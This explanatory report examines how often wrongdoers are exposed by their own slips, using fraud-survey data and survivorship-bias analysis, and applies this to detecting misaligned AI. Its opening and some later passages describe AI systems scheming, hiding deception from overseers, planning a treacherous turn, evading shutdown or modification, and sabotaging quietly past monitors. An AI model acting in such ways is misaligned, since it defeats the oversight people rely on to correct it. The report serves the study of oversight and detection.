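# How often sophisticated bad actors are caught by their own mistakes, and what this implies for misaligned AI

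## What counts as being caught by one's own mistake

Self-exposure is the discovery of wrongdoing through the wrongdoer's own error, a visible side effect or a confession, when nobody was looking for it. This includes a burglar who drops his wallet in the victim's hall, but not one whom detectives trace through months of pawnshop receipts. Auditors, police forces and counter-intelligence services have long had reason to ask how much of their success depends on self-exposure, and the people who oversee advanced AI systems now do too. Some of them expect that a misaligned AI system would make visible mistakes early, while there was still time to correct it. The experience with human offenders that seems to support this expectation comes almost entirely from offenders who failed.

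A misaligned AI is an AI system that acts against what its developers or users intend. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called Claude's actions in a set of 2026 cybersecurity incidents misaligned, while judging that those actions stayed within a narrow scope. An agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. A model may write out its reasoning before it answers or acts, and this text is called its chain of thought. Developers can also store a transcript of everything the model wrote and did during one run, a kind of record that detectives seldom have for a human suspect.

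In an essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel made an early argument for expecting slips. He reasoned that a learning system with limited resources would find it much simpler to take on human values than to learn to fake them, partly because lies soon become hard to maintain. The argument assumes that the system has little computing power beyond what its teachers' requests demand, so it is weaker for a system with capacity to spare. The opposite scenario is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own ends once nobody can stop it. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, calls Goertzel's scenario the "sordid stumble". According to the entry, which scenario occurs depends on factors such as how common deception is and how easily training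 produces capability compared with good aims.

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) argues that a misaligned AI generally has reason to avoid detection, because people who find out that it is misaligned will often shut it down or modify it, and either step can prevent it from reaching its goals. In his earlier *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith accepted that "warning shots", early and tangible failures, would draw attention, but doubted that attention would be enough if the underlying problem was hard. He also pointed out that the most worrying kind of failure, in which a system behaves well in testing but plans to seek power after release, requires a fairly sophisticated system. Crude systems may therefore provide many warnings without showing this kind of failure. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that if developers leave traits such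 as self-preservation in place, efforts to detect deception may select for AIs that are good at hiding it.

### The routes to discovery

A discovery route is the event that first makes wrongdoing known to someone who can act on it. The four routes are self-exposure, monitoring, tips and later searches of records. Monitoring is any process set up in advance to look for wrongdoing, such as audits, alerts, surveillance or regular reviews of records. A tip is a report from a person who noticed or knew something, whether or not the wrongdoer's error prompted it. In a later search, someone checks old files or transcripts for wrongdoing that nobody noticed at the time.

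Real cases mix these, and the same mistake can lead to discovery by different routes. Suppose an accounts clerk invents a supplier, pays its invoices into her own bank account, and accidentally enters her home address on the supplier's file. If the company's software compares supplier addresses with staff addresses every week and raises an alert, the route is monitoring. If a colleague recognises the street and mentions it to the finance director, the route is a tip. If the post office returns a letter sent to the supplier, and the finance director sees the clerk's address on the envelope, the clerk has exposed herself, because her mistake revealed the fraud without monitoring or a tip.

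AI cases can be similarly mixed. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method at OpenAI in which reasoning models study real conversations and infer from users' responses that a model has done something wrong. The user's reaction works somewhat like a tip, although the user may not have meant to report anything, and the discovery comes from reviewing the conversation afterwards.

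This report uses two counts to handle the mixed cases. The narrow count includes a case only if the error alone brought it to someone able to act. The broad count also includes cases where an alert, an informant or a searcher made the discovery but would have missed it without the wrongdoer's error. In both counts, "error" also covers visible side effects and confessions. The clerk belongs in the broad count in every version of her story, but in the narrow count only if the returned letter exposes her.

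The narrow count is more useful for deciding whether to go without monitoring, because it excludes every case that required a working alert or an attentive colleague. To estimate how much existing monitoring depends on offenders being careless, a reader needs the broad count. Published records often omit what first made an informant suspicious, and when they do, the broad count can only be given as a range.

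### Discovery share and detection rate

Surveys of workplace fraud typically collect cases that have come to light and sort them by the route that exposed them. A route's discovery share is the fraction of caught cases that were caught by that route. The detection rate is the fraction of all cases, caught and uncaught, that were caught. Multiplying a route's discovery share by the detection rate gives the fraction of all offenders whom that route exposes.

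A hypothetical group of 1,000 offenders, half careless and half careful, shows how much these figures can differ. The authorities catch 60% of the careless offenders and 5% of the careful ones. Of those caught, 80% of the careless and 20% of the careful are caught through their own mistakes.

| | Offenders | Caught | Caught through slips | Slips as a share of catches | Slips as a share of all offenders |
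|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 500 | 300 | 240 | 80% | 48% |
| Careful | 500 | 25 | 5 | 20% | 1% |
| Together | 1,000 | 325 | 245 | 75% | 24.5% |

Three in four of the 325 cases on file began with a slip, but slips expose fewer than a quarter of all offenders and one in a hundred of the careful ones. An investigator who saw only the files could wrongly conclude that most offenders give themselves away. The files also underrepresent careful offenders, who make up half of the population but only 25 of the 325 people caught, about 8%.

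If the careful group grows from 500 to 5,000 and nothing else changes, the authorities catch 550 people, 290 of them through slips, so the discovery share drops from 75% to 53%. Slips still seem to explain most of the catches, but they expose only 5.3% of all offenders, down from 24.5%. A population can therefore become much better at hiding while the record of caught cases changes only moderately.

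The detection rate also determines how strongly an absence of detected incidents suggests that no misconduct occurred. If overseers detect a fraction d of misconduct, and we ignore false alarms, then detecting nothing multiplies the odds that misconduct occurred by 1 − d. If the probability of misconduct was initially 50%, detecting nothing lowers it to about 29% when the detection rate is 60%, but only to about 49% when the rate is 5%.

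Assessments of current AI models rest partly on the absence of known incidents. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of the model's misaligned actions causing a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident had the model not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. This record is reasonable evidence about conduct that would cause an obvious incident within weeks, but much weaker evidence about quiet sabotage, whose effects might take much longer to surface.

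### Survivorship bias, with the filter reversed

Survivorship bias is a false conclusion drawn from cases that passed a filter. In the popular version of the usual example, officers in the Second World War saw that returning American bombers had most of their damage on the fuselage and planned to put armour there. The statistician Abraham Wald told them to armour the engines instead, because planes with damaged engines had not come back.

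In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, the mathematician Bill Casselman found very little evidence for the best parts of this story. Wald's surviving memoranda are highly technical and contain no advice on where to put armour. There is better evidence for the core of the story. W. Allen Wallis, who wrote a memoir of Wald's wartime research group, recalled that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits on returning planes, and that Wald worked out methods for estimating how vulnerable each part was.

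Those methods amount to more than a clever remark. Wald (1980), in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, a reprint of memoranda from about 1943, worked through a hypothetical mission in which 400 planes set out and 359 returned. Of the whole fleet, 60% came back without a hit, 17% with one, and smaller fractions with two, three and four. Let q be a plane's chance of surviving any single hit, and suppose that earlier hits do not change it. If a fraction a₂ of the fleet returned with two hits, then a₂/q² would have taken two hits had the bullets been harmless dummies. The same correction works for every number of hits, and the corrected fractions must add up to all the planes that took any hit at all:

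a₁/q + a₂/q² + a₃/q³ + a₄/q⁴ = 1 − a₀

With these numbers q is 0.85, so an average hit downs a plane 15% of the time. Wald then estimated the risk for each part of the plane. The engines made up 26.9% of the plane's surface and should have taken the same share of hits if hits fall in proportion to area, but they had only 19.3% of the hits on returning planes. The chance of surviving an engine hit is therefore 0.85 × 0.193/0.269, or 0.61, so 39% of engine hits brought the plane down. The fuselage showed more hits than its area would predict, and 5% of fuselage hits brought the plane down.

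Wald could inspect only the planes that survived, whereas an investigator of wrongdoing can inspect only the offenders who failed. Since mistakes are one reason offenders fail, they will be more common in the case files than among offenders at large, just as engine damage was rarer among the planes that returned than among all the planes that flew. We would therefore expect a long list of criminals undone by silly mistakes whether most criminals make them or only a few do and the rest stay free.

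Wald knew that 400 planes had set out, so he knew how many were missing. Investigators of crime usually have no such total. Nobody has a list of all the frauds committed last year, for example, so anyone estimating a detection rate has to find a substitute for that list, and the quality of the substitute limits how accurate the estimate can be.

### Repeated acts

Even a careful offender who is unlikely to slip on any one occasion may slip eventually. If each act carries a probability p of exposure, and the acts are independent of one another, the chance of at least one exposure in n acts is

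1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each act independently has a chance p of exposing the actor, the chance of getting through n acts is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of being exposed at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Wald's memoranda contain the same expression for the chance that n hits down a plane, assuming every hit is equally dangerous. When p is 5%, the chance of exposure reaches 64% after twenty acts. When p is 0.1%, it is still less than 10% after a hundred acts and takes about a thousand to reach 63%.

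*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (David Robert Grimes, 2016) applies the formula to secrets that many people share, where n is the number of people and p is each person's yearly chance of leaking. Grimes estimated p from three exposed scandals. The lowest value, about 4 in a million, came from the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, which he assumed 30,000 people had kept secret for six years. Even at that rate, he calculated, conspiracies of a thousand people or more soon become impossible to keep secret.

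That result doesn't apply well to a wrongdoer who works alone. At Grimes's lowest rate, one person keeping a secret for ten years would have about a 4 in 100,000 chance of leaking it. His rate, p, also combines accidental leaks with deliberate ones, and all three of his scandals broke because an insider chose to speak out, so they count as tips and not as wrongdoers' own mistakes. Grimes also conceded that estimating p only from exposed conspiracies might make it too high, though he thought his cautious choices elsewhere more than made up for this.

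Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose the average risk per act is 5% because half of all offenders run a 10% risk each time and the other half use a method that the monitoring cannot detect. After twenty acts, the formula predicts that 64% of offenders will have exposed themselves, but the true figure is 44%, and it can never pass 50%. Offenders may also learn from near misses, which lowers p over time. Dependence can also help the overseer, as when a shortfall in the accounts grows with each theft and becomes harder to explain. Wald's more general treatment of planes similarly assumed that each further hit was at least as dangerous as the one before.

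For AI agents, n can be very large. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) notes that models built for long tasks are persistent, which gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use of one such model, the company saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed, and it paused access. More opportunities for misconduct also mean more chances of being caught, provided that the risks are reasonably independent. Independence is doubtful for copies of a single model, because they share the same habits, and a monitor that misses a trick in one copy may well miss it in all of them.

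The formula doesn't help with harm that takes a single act, because n is then 1 and the chance of exposure is just p.

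## How discovered workplace frauds came to light

There is an unusually large record of how fraud by employees is discovered. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), which trains and certifies fraud investigators, has collected cases from its members since the 1990s. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, which together cost the victims more than $3.4 billion. ACFE defines occupational fraud as using one's job for personal enrichment by deliberately misusing the employer's resources or assets. Theft or misuse of assets occurred in 90% of the cases, corruption in 45% and false financial statements in 6%, and many cases involved more than one of these.

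In an online survey between July and September 2025, fraud examiners each described the largest fraud they had investigated since January 2024. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who the culprit was. ACFE received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402 of them. The sample leans towards large frauds because each respondent described only their largest case, and 29% of them had investigated more than 20 cases in two years.

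ACFE asked how each fraud first came to light and sorts the routes into active and passive, which its 2018 *Report to the Nations* defines most fully. A route is active if someone was deliberately searching for misconduct or had set up a control to detect it. It is passive if the organisation learned of the fraud by accident, through a confession, or from an outsider's unsolicited notice. Tips and external audits can be either.

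| Discovery route (2026) | Share of cases | ACFE's class | Median months before discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | Either | 12 |
| Internal audit | 15% | Active | 12 |
| Management review | 13% | Active | 12 |
| Document examination | 5% | Active | 12 |
| Account reconciliation | 5% | Active | 8 |
| Other | 5% | – | – |
| By accident | 4% | Passive | 12 |
| Automated transaction or data monitoring | 3% | Active | 7 |
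| Surveillance or monitoring | 2% | Active | 6 |
| External audit | 2% | Either | 18 |
| Notification by the police | 2% | Passive | 24 |
| Confession | 1% | Passive | 14 |

In a management review, managers check accounts, transactions or procedures against company policy. In account reconciliation, someone compares two records that should agree, such as the ledger and the bank statement. Together, the active routes make up 43% of the cases, the same share as tips, and the passive routes make up 7%.

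### How many discoveries began with a slip

The narrow count is 5%, made up of accident (4%) and confession (1%). Adding notifications by the police would bring it to 7%, on the generous assumption that every one of them began with a slip that nobody was looking for. Even the 5% is only a rough measure of offenders' mistakes. A manager who opens the wrong folder and finds a second set of accounts has discovered the fraud by accident, but it is debatable whether the offender made a mistake. A clerk may confess because she has heard that the auditors are coming, in which case monitoring partly led to the discovery. ACFE also doesn't break down the separate 5% of cases it lists under "other".

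The broad count has a much wider range, from 5% if no tips began with an offender's error or a visible side effect to 48% if all of them did. Each 10% of tips that began this way adds about four percentage points. Including the police notifications would raise the upper end to 50%.

The sources of the tips help a little in deciding which ones belong in the broad count. Employees gave 55% of them, customers 21% and suppliers 11%, while 14% were anonymous (some cases had more than one source). A customer who complains that a payment never reached their account has noticed a side effect of the theft, so most customers' tips probably belong in the broad count. If no other tips did, the broad count would be about 14%. A supplier who reports a demand for a bribe has seen part of the fraud itself, because the offender had to make the demand to commit it. An accomplice who changes sides also knows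 about the fraud from being involved in it, and 49% of the frauds had more than one perpetrator. In 2018 ACFE found that tips had exposed 50% of corruption cases, against 38% of asset thefts and 38% of false financial statements. We would expect this difference if many informants knew about the fraud because it involved them.

The figure of about one half is an upper limit only for slips and tips together. The broad count also includes frauds found by audits and reviews that would have missed a more careful offender. For instance, an auditor might notice that a supplier's invoice numbers run in an unbroken sequence, which suggests it has no other customers. Audits, reviews and other monitoring produced 45% of the discoveries, but the published results don't show how many of these depended on such a mistake.

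Better questions would narrow the range considerably. Examiners could ask each informant what they noticed first, and record whether it was a mistake by the offender, a side effect of the fraud, or something the offender had told them. For audits, examiners would need to judge whether the same check would have caught a competent version of the fraud. That is hard to judge afterwards, but an employer could test its auditors by planting false invoices, some with typical mistakes and some without, and comparing how many of each they find.

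The narrow count also depends on what other means of detecting fraud the employer has. In ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2022*, organisations with a hotline discovered 47% of their cases through tips and 4% by accident, compared with 31% and 7% for those without one. An early tip can end a fraud before the offender makes a mistake that would have exposed it. In the 2026 sample, 80% of the victims had an internal audit department and 73% had a hotline, so the 5% mostly measures how often a slip exposed a fraud before several other methods could. Without monitoring or a hotline, slips would presumably account for a larger share of discoveries, although some of those discoveries would come later.

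### Behavioural warning signs

According to ACFE, 84% of the fraudsters displayed at least one behavioural red flag, a far larger number that seems to support the idea that offenders give themselves away. The press release for the 2026 edition led with this figure (Folsom Local News, *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag*, 2026). Examiners chose from a list of 20 traits. The most common was living beyond one's means (39%), followed by financial difficulties (29%) and an unusually close association with a supplier or customer (17%). The list also includes irritability, bullying, divorce or family problems, and complaints about pay.

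The examiners filled in this list after the investigation, when they knew who was guilty. People who know that a colleague stole $100,000 will easily remember the new car, and they may remember a bad temper as defensiveness. More importantly, ACFE has no matching figure for honest employees. If each of the 20 traits occurred independently in 9% of honest staff, about 85% of them would show at least one. The share would be lower if the traits clustered, as they do in practice (divorce often brings money trouble, for example). Without the actual figure for honest staff, nobody can tell how much a red flag raises the probability of fraud.

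ACFE's figures also give little support to its claim that employees with fraud awareness training were more than twice as likely to submit a tip that exposed a fraud. ACFE bases this on the finding that 71% of the employees who submitted such tips worked for organisations that provided the training, while 29% worked for organisations that didn't. But 67% of all the victim organisations in the survey provided it, so we would expect a figure close to 71% even if training made hardly any difference.

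Many of the red flags also have little to do with mistakes. Financial difficulties may be a motive for fraud and may have begun long before it. Living beyond one's means is the most plausible side effect of fraud, because the stolen money pays for the spending, but it counts as self-exposure only if it led someone to the fraud. The survey doesn't link red flags to how the frauds were discovered. Some of the tips may well have started with a colleague who wondered how someone could afford a car or a holiday. Those cases are already included in the 43%, so adding the red flags would count them twice.

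Fraudsters who showed red flags had a higher median loss than those who showed none ($125,000 against $94,000), whereas we might expect a lower one if red flags regularly exposed people. This is weak evidence either way, because larger thefts can pay for more conspicuous spending and examiners may look harder at the offender's life in a large case. The traits associated with the longest frauds are more informative. Cases involving bullying, a "wheeler-dealer" attitude, unwillingness to share duties or refusal to take holidays had median durations of 18 to 24 months, against 12 for the whole sample. Some of these traits may help to hide the fraud. An accountant who never takes a holiday may be keeping a substitute away from the books, and a bully may be discouraging colleagues from reporting.

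The red flags shown by 84% of fraudsters therefore can't go into the narrow count without evidence of what they led to. The other 16% showed no red flag, even to an investigator looking back with full knowledge of the case.

### Time, money and rank

ACFE concludes that active methods can uncover fraud up to four times faster than passive ones. That is true of the extremes, as the median time to detection in 2026 was 6 months for surveillance and 24 months for police notification. But accidental discovery, though also passive, had a median of 12 months, the same as tips, internal audits and management reviews.

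Discovering a fraud by accident used to take longer. The median time was 23 months in ACFE's 2022 edition and 18 months in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024). Part of the fall may be chance, because these medians come from small groups. The 2024 edition's table of losses had only 83 accidental discoveries.

For losses by route, the 2024 figures are safer than those for 2026, because a chart and a statistical table in the 2026 edition disagree. The highest median loss is $890,000 in the chart and $500,000 in the table. In 2024 the medians were:

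| Discovery route (2024) | Median loss | Median months before discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance or monitoring | $65,000 | 6 |
| Automated transaction or data monitoring | $83,000 | 6 |
| Internal audit | $100,000 | 12 |
| By accident | $110,000 | 18 |
| Account reconciliation | $118,000 | 9 |
| Confession | $121,000 | 21 |
| Management review | $125,000 | 14 |
| Document examination | $133,000 | 12 |
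| Tip | $155,000 | 12 |
| External audit | $227,000 | 18 |
| Notification by the police | $675,000 | 24 |

Monitoring could produce this pattern by catching frauds early, before they grow, or by catching only the simple ones. In the second case, frauds that software and cameras miss would continue until someone revealed them or the police contacted the employer. ACFE (2004) noted that the frauds its members discovered through internal controls were relatively small, with a median loss of $40,000. Comparisons between employers are also hard to interpret. In 2026 the median fraud lasted 8 months where the employer carried out surprise audits and 16 months where it did not, but employers who pay for surprise audits probably differ in other ways.

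The differences by rank are large, and they have lasted across editions.

| Perpetrator (2026) | Share of cases | Median duration | Median loss | Loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 41% | 8 months | $50,000 | $6,300 |
| Manager | 41% | 14 months | $125,000 | $8,900 |
| Owner or executive | 16% | 23 months | $475,000 | $20,700 |

Owners and executives caused about nine and a half times the median loss of ordinary employees. Their frauds lasted nearly three times as long and took a little over three times as much each month, so duration and monthly losses contributed about equally to the difference. Median duration also rose with rank in earlier editions. For employees, managers, and owners and executives respectively, it was 12, 18 and 24 months in ACFE's *2020 Report to the Nations* (2020), 8, 16 and 18 months in the 2022 edition, and 8, 18 and 24 months in the 2024 edition.

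The formula for repeated acts converts these medians into a rough monthly risk of discovery. If that risk stayed constant and every fraud eventually came to light, a median of 8 months would correspond to about 8% a month, and 23 months to about 3%. Both assumptions are doubtful. The data include no durations for offenders who are never caught, so if executives escape more often than clerks, the real gap is wider than the gap between the medians.

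Better-placed offenders therefore seem to last longer, at least among those who are eventually caught. It is less clear that this is because they make fewer mistakes. Senior staff have access to larger sums, and fewer people have the standing to question them. The type of fraud also varies with rank. False financial statements featured in 20% of cases from executive and upper management departments, compared with 6% overall, and these frauds lasted a median of 24 months whoever committed them. When ACFE asked which weakness in the employer's controls had contributed most, examiners blamed the overriding of existing controls in about a fifth of cases at every rank. They blamed a poor tone at the top in 20% of cases involving owners or executives, compared with 7% of all cases.

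The median fraud lasted 12 months whether it had one perpetrator, two, or three or more. This counts against a simple version of Grimes's argument about conspiracies, in which each additional person who knows the secret brings exposure closer. Accomplices may have added potential informants but also helped to defeat the controls, for example when the person who approves a payment colludes with the person who requests it. The median loss from frauds by three or more people was $324,000, about six times the median for frauds by one person.

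Most offenders also tried to hide their fraud. In 39% of the cases they created false physical documents and in 33% they altered genuine ones, while 11% of the cases involved no concealment. The offenders in that 11% may not all have been careless, since some may have had nobody to hide from. In 2018, when only 3% of the cases involved no concealment, ACFE found that an owner or executive had committed every one of them. Two years later the figure was 12%, and a change in the questions or the sample seems a more likely explanation for such an abrupt jump than a change in offenders. If unconcealed frauds are easier to discover, they make up less than 11% of all frauds, for the same reason that careless offenders are overrepresented among discovered cases in the earlier hypothetical example.

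### Earlier editions

The share of frauds discovered by each method has barely changed since 2018, but the older editions look quite different. According to the *Journal of Accountancy*, 25% of the frauds in the 2006 edition were discovered by accident, and *CFO* gives 20% for the 2008 edition.

| Edition | Cases | Tips | By accident | Confession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 1,134 | 34% | 25% | – |
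| 2008 | 959 | 46% | 20% | – |
| 2018 | 2,690 | 40% | 7% | 1% |
| 2020 | 2,504 | 43% | 5% | 1% |
| 2022 | 2,110 | 42% | 5% | 1% |
| 2024 | 1,921 | 43% | 5% | 1–2% |
| 2026 | 2,402 | 43% | 4% | 1% |

Tips have been the most common way of discovering fraud in every edition of ACFE's report. Accident came second in the 2002 edition, which reported that the average scheme lasted 18 months before discovery. In 2004, accident still ranked ahead of internal controls. Internal audit and management review have held the two places behind tips only since 2010.

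Changes in the survey probably explain a good part of the fall, though offenders may also have become less clumsy over those years, or employers quicker to find them by other means. In 2006 some companies gave more than one initial route for a case, which inflates every share. The 2010 edition was the first to include cases from outside the United States. The list of routes also seems to have changed. The 2006 results, as the Journal of Accountancy summarised them, had a single heading for internal controls and none for management review or document examination. A fraud found because a manager noticed something odd in a bank statement might have been counted under accident then and under management review now. Management review, document examination and accident add up to 22% in 2026, close to the share for accident alone in 2008, which is consistent with cases having been reclassified but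 doesn't prove it.

This matters more for the narrow count than the stability of the recent figures does. The 5% count assumes that a manager's review is a form of monitoring, as ACFE's glossary suggests by describing review as a process. If examiners also use the category for managers who happen upon a fraud during ordinary work, some of the 13% in that category should be counted as accidental discoveries. An analyst who relied on the 2008 edition would have put the narrow count at 20% or more.

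Regional figures from 2026 give no sign that slips dominate in any region. Accidental discoveries ranged from 1% of cases in Southern Asia to 5% in the United States and Canada and in Latin America and the Caribbean. Confessions accounted for 1% of cases in every region except Eastern Europe and Western and Central Asia, where they accounted for 3% of only 72 cases. The share discovered through tips varied much more, from 36% in the United States and Canada to 54% in Latin America and the Caribbean.

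### Frauds outside the survey

The survey covers only frauds that an examiner investigated and traced to a culprit. This distorts the share attributed to each method of discovery in more than one direction. The survey may undercount self-exposure, because an employee who confesses to a small theft may resign without any examiner hearing of it. It also omits offenders who leave an obvious loss but hide their identity well, which has the opposite effect. ACFE conceded in 2024 that some of its findings about victims probably depend more on which kinds of organisation hire fraud examiners than on how often each kind suffers fraud. Organisations that employ examiners are also likely to have more audits and hotlines than the average small firm, which would raise the share of discoveries that come from monitoring and tips.

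The survey reveals little about whether offenders had committed fraud before without being caught. In 2026, 88% of the perpetrators had never been charged with fraud, and 85% had no known history of being disciplined for it by an employer. Some were presumably first offenders, but others may have stolen from previous employers for years without anyone noticing, and the survey answers don't distinguish the two groups. Long tenure doesn't show that someone had been stealing for long either, because a person with ten years of service may have started only recently.

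The ACFE survey shows how discovered frauds came to light, but not what share of all frauds are discovered. On a narrow count, slips exposed 5% of the discovered offenders. That would be 5% of all offenders if employers discover every fraud, and fewer than 2% if they discover one in three. ACFE also publishes a figure for the total cost of fraud, based on its members' estimate that organisations lose 5% of revenue to it each year, but this is professional opinion about money and can't show how many offenders there are. Other researchers have tried to estimate undiscovered fraud by different methods.

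## How much company fraud, price-fixing and tax evasion is never found

To estimate how much wrongdoing goes undiscovered, researchers look for times when someone searched much harder than usual. The extra cases found indicate how much ordinary scrutiny misses. For fraud by large companies, the best such opportunity followed the collapse of the auditing firm Arthur Andersen.

### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

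In 2001 Andersen audited about a fifth of the large companies listed on US stock markets, including the energy company Enron. That October, Enron acknowledged an inquiry by the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and both Enron and Andersen collapsed in the scandal that followed. Andersen's other clients had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to look for problems in accounts that a discredited rival had approved. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) also searched these companies for similar fraud.

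*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 companies that had other auditors, all with assets above $750 million. It counted only frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Nobody had expected Andersen to collapse, so fear of the extra scrutiny that followed can't have affected how many of these frauds began.

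Let F be the share of ordinary companies that commit fraud and d the detection rate under ordinary scrutiny. The share of ordinary companies with a discovered fraud is then F × d. For former Andersen clients, the same share is F′ × d′. Dividing one by the other gives

(F × d) / (F′ × d′) = discovered share among other companies / discovered share among former Andersen clients

The right-hand side is observable. If we assume Andersen's clients were as likely to commit fraud as other companies, F and F′ cancel on the left. If we also assume the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among them, d′ is 1 and only d remains.

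Dyck and colleagues made this calculation for four measures of fraud. For each, they report the total number of cases and the ratio, which together give the split between the two groups.

| Measure | Found among 353 former Andersen clients | Found among 2,404 other companies | Detection rate (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed by an auditor | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| Restated accounts, excluding clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
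| All securities fraud in shareholder lawsuits | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| SEC enforcement over accounting | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

Their best estimate is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. It pools only the first two measures, because new auditors are well placed to find false accounts but less likely to discover, say, that a client has hidden a price-fixing deal from its shareholders. Pooling all four measures gives 0.38.

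The estimate implies that two-thirds of frauds go undetected, and Dyck and colleagues regard this as a lower bound. The new auditors and journalists probably missed some frauds at former Andersen clients. If they exposed only 80% of them, the detection rate elsewhere would be 0.33 × 0.8, or about 0.26. Enron's collapse also brought more scrutiny than usual to the comparison group, companies that Andersen had never audited. And about a quarter of Andersen's clients followed their old audit partner to a new firm. The confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in the counts, not for these sources of bias.

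The detection rate also gives an estimate of how common fraud is. In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.4% of large listed companies were committing a securities fraud that eventually came to light. Dividing by the detection rate of 0.33 suggests that about 10% were committing fraud, whether or not it was ever found, with an interval from 7% to 14%. However, the 0.33 comes from accounting fraud, while the 3.4% covers a wider class of misconduct. Using that class's own detection rate of 0.47 would give 7%. "Fraud" is also a loose term, because companies nearly always settle securities fraud lawsuits before a verdict, so courts have rarely ruled on whether anyone meant to deceive.

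At this detection rate, someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that a large company is committing fraud should still put the chance at about 7% after learning that no one has detected any.

### Whether Andersen's clients were like other companies

The first assumption looks doubtful because a court convicted Andersen of obstructing justice, though the conviction was unanimously overturned on appeal. If Andersen's clients had been twice as likely to commit fraud as other companies, half of the gap in the table would reflect extra fraud, and the true detection rate would be about 0.66.

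Dyck and colleagues therefore compared Andersen's clients with other companies in 1998–2000, before the scandal. A lax auditor's clients might have many more hidden frauds than other companies but no more discovered ones, so they also used two scores, developed by other researchers, that predict manipulation from patterns in a company's published accounts. On one score, 59% of Andersen's clients exceeded the warning threshold, compared with 62% of other companies. On the other, 32% did, compared with 41%. Restatements were somewhat more common among Andersen's clients (16.4% against 13.7%), but the difference could easily be chance. If the difference was real, the detection rate for restatements would rise from 0.34 to about 0.40, which would not change the main conclusion.

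Andersen also had a different mix of clients, with twice the usual share of utilities and relatively few banks. When Dyck and colleagues left out one industry at a time, the rate for restatements stayed between 0.31 and 0.37. But the rate for frauds exposed by auditors doubled to 0.59 without communication and transport companies, and was no longer statistically distinguishable from 1, although they describe all their results as substantially unchanged. The auditor measure is based on 21 cases, so a few companies can change it a lot. Most of the evidence comes from the restatements, which cover 168 cases.

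A further check covered 2004 to 2006, when the special interest in Andersen's former clients had presumably faded. If those companies were unusually prone to fraud, they should still have had more discoveries than other companies. The ratios were 0.98 for SEC enforcement, 1.12 for restatements and 0.63 for shareholder lawsuits, none significantly different from 1. If the new auditors had only brought forward discoveries that would have happened anyway, the other companies should have caught up in these later years, and there is little sign that they did.

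Dyck and colleagues also cite work on the backdating of share options, which shows that a fraud can leave visible traces for years without being found. Companies grant executives options to buy shares at the price on a given day, and some executives secretly looked back and picked a day when the price had been low. At 12% of listed companies between 1996 and 2005, chief executives or directors had received options on the day of the month when the share price was lowest. Some of them were lucky. Before a 2005 study, people did not understand the practice, so the suspicious dates did not lead to anyone being caught.

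### Who exposed the known frauds

In an earlier study, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) read about 800 news articles per case to try to identify who first brought to light 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower, because the scandal was already breaking when her information came out. A year later they classified every case again without looking at their first answers.

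Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, and the media and regulators from outside finance exposed 13% each. Auditors exposed 10%, the SEC 7% and shareholders 3%. People whose job was to find fraud, or whose money was at stake, therefore exposed fewer frauds than people who came across them in the course of other work. If only a third of frauds come to light, employees expose about 6% of all frauds.

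Like the tips in the fraud examiners' survey, these shares don't show what the informants had noticed. But comparing industries gives some evidence of what employees know. In health care, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, against 14% in other industries. Much of that industry's revenue comes from the US government, and a person who reports fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. Unless health-care executives are unusually bad at hiding fraud, employees elsewhere probably know of many frauds that they never report.

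Employees have good reason to keep quiet. Of those who blew the whistle under their own names, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their responsibilities change significantly.

The share of frauds that each group discovered also changed quickly when auditors and regulators tried harder. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals and a new auditing standard in 2002, the auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% and the SEC's from 5% to 10%. The frauds auditors found in the later period were not necessarily clumsier than the ones they had missed before.

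### Bernard Madoff

Bernard Madoff, a New York financier, ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays investors "profits" out of other investors' money. The SEC received six complaints about his business between 1992 and 2008, according to JURIST's *SEC inspector general report details Madoff investigation errors* (2009). One came in 2005 from Harry Markopolos, an independent fraud investigator, who doubted that Madoff's fund could be earning the returns it reported.

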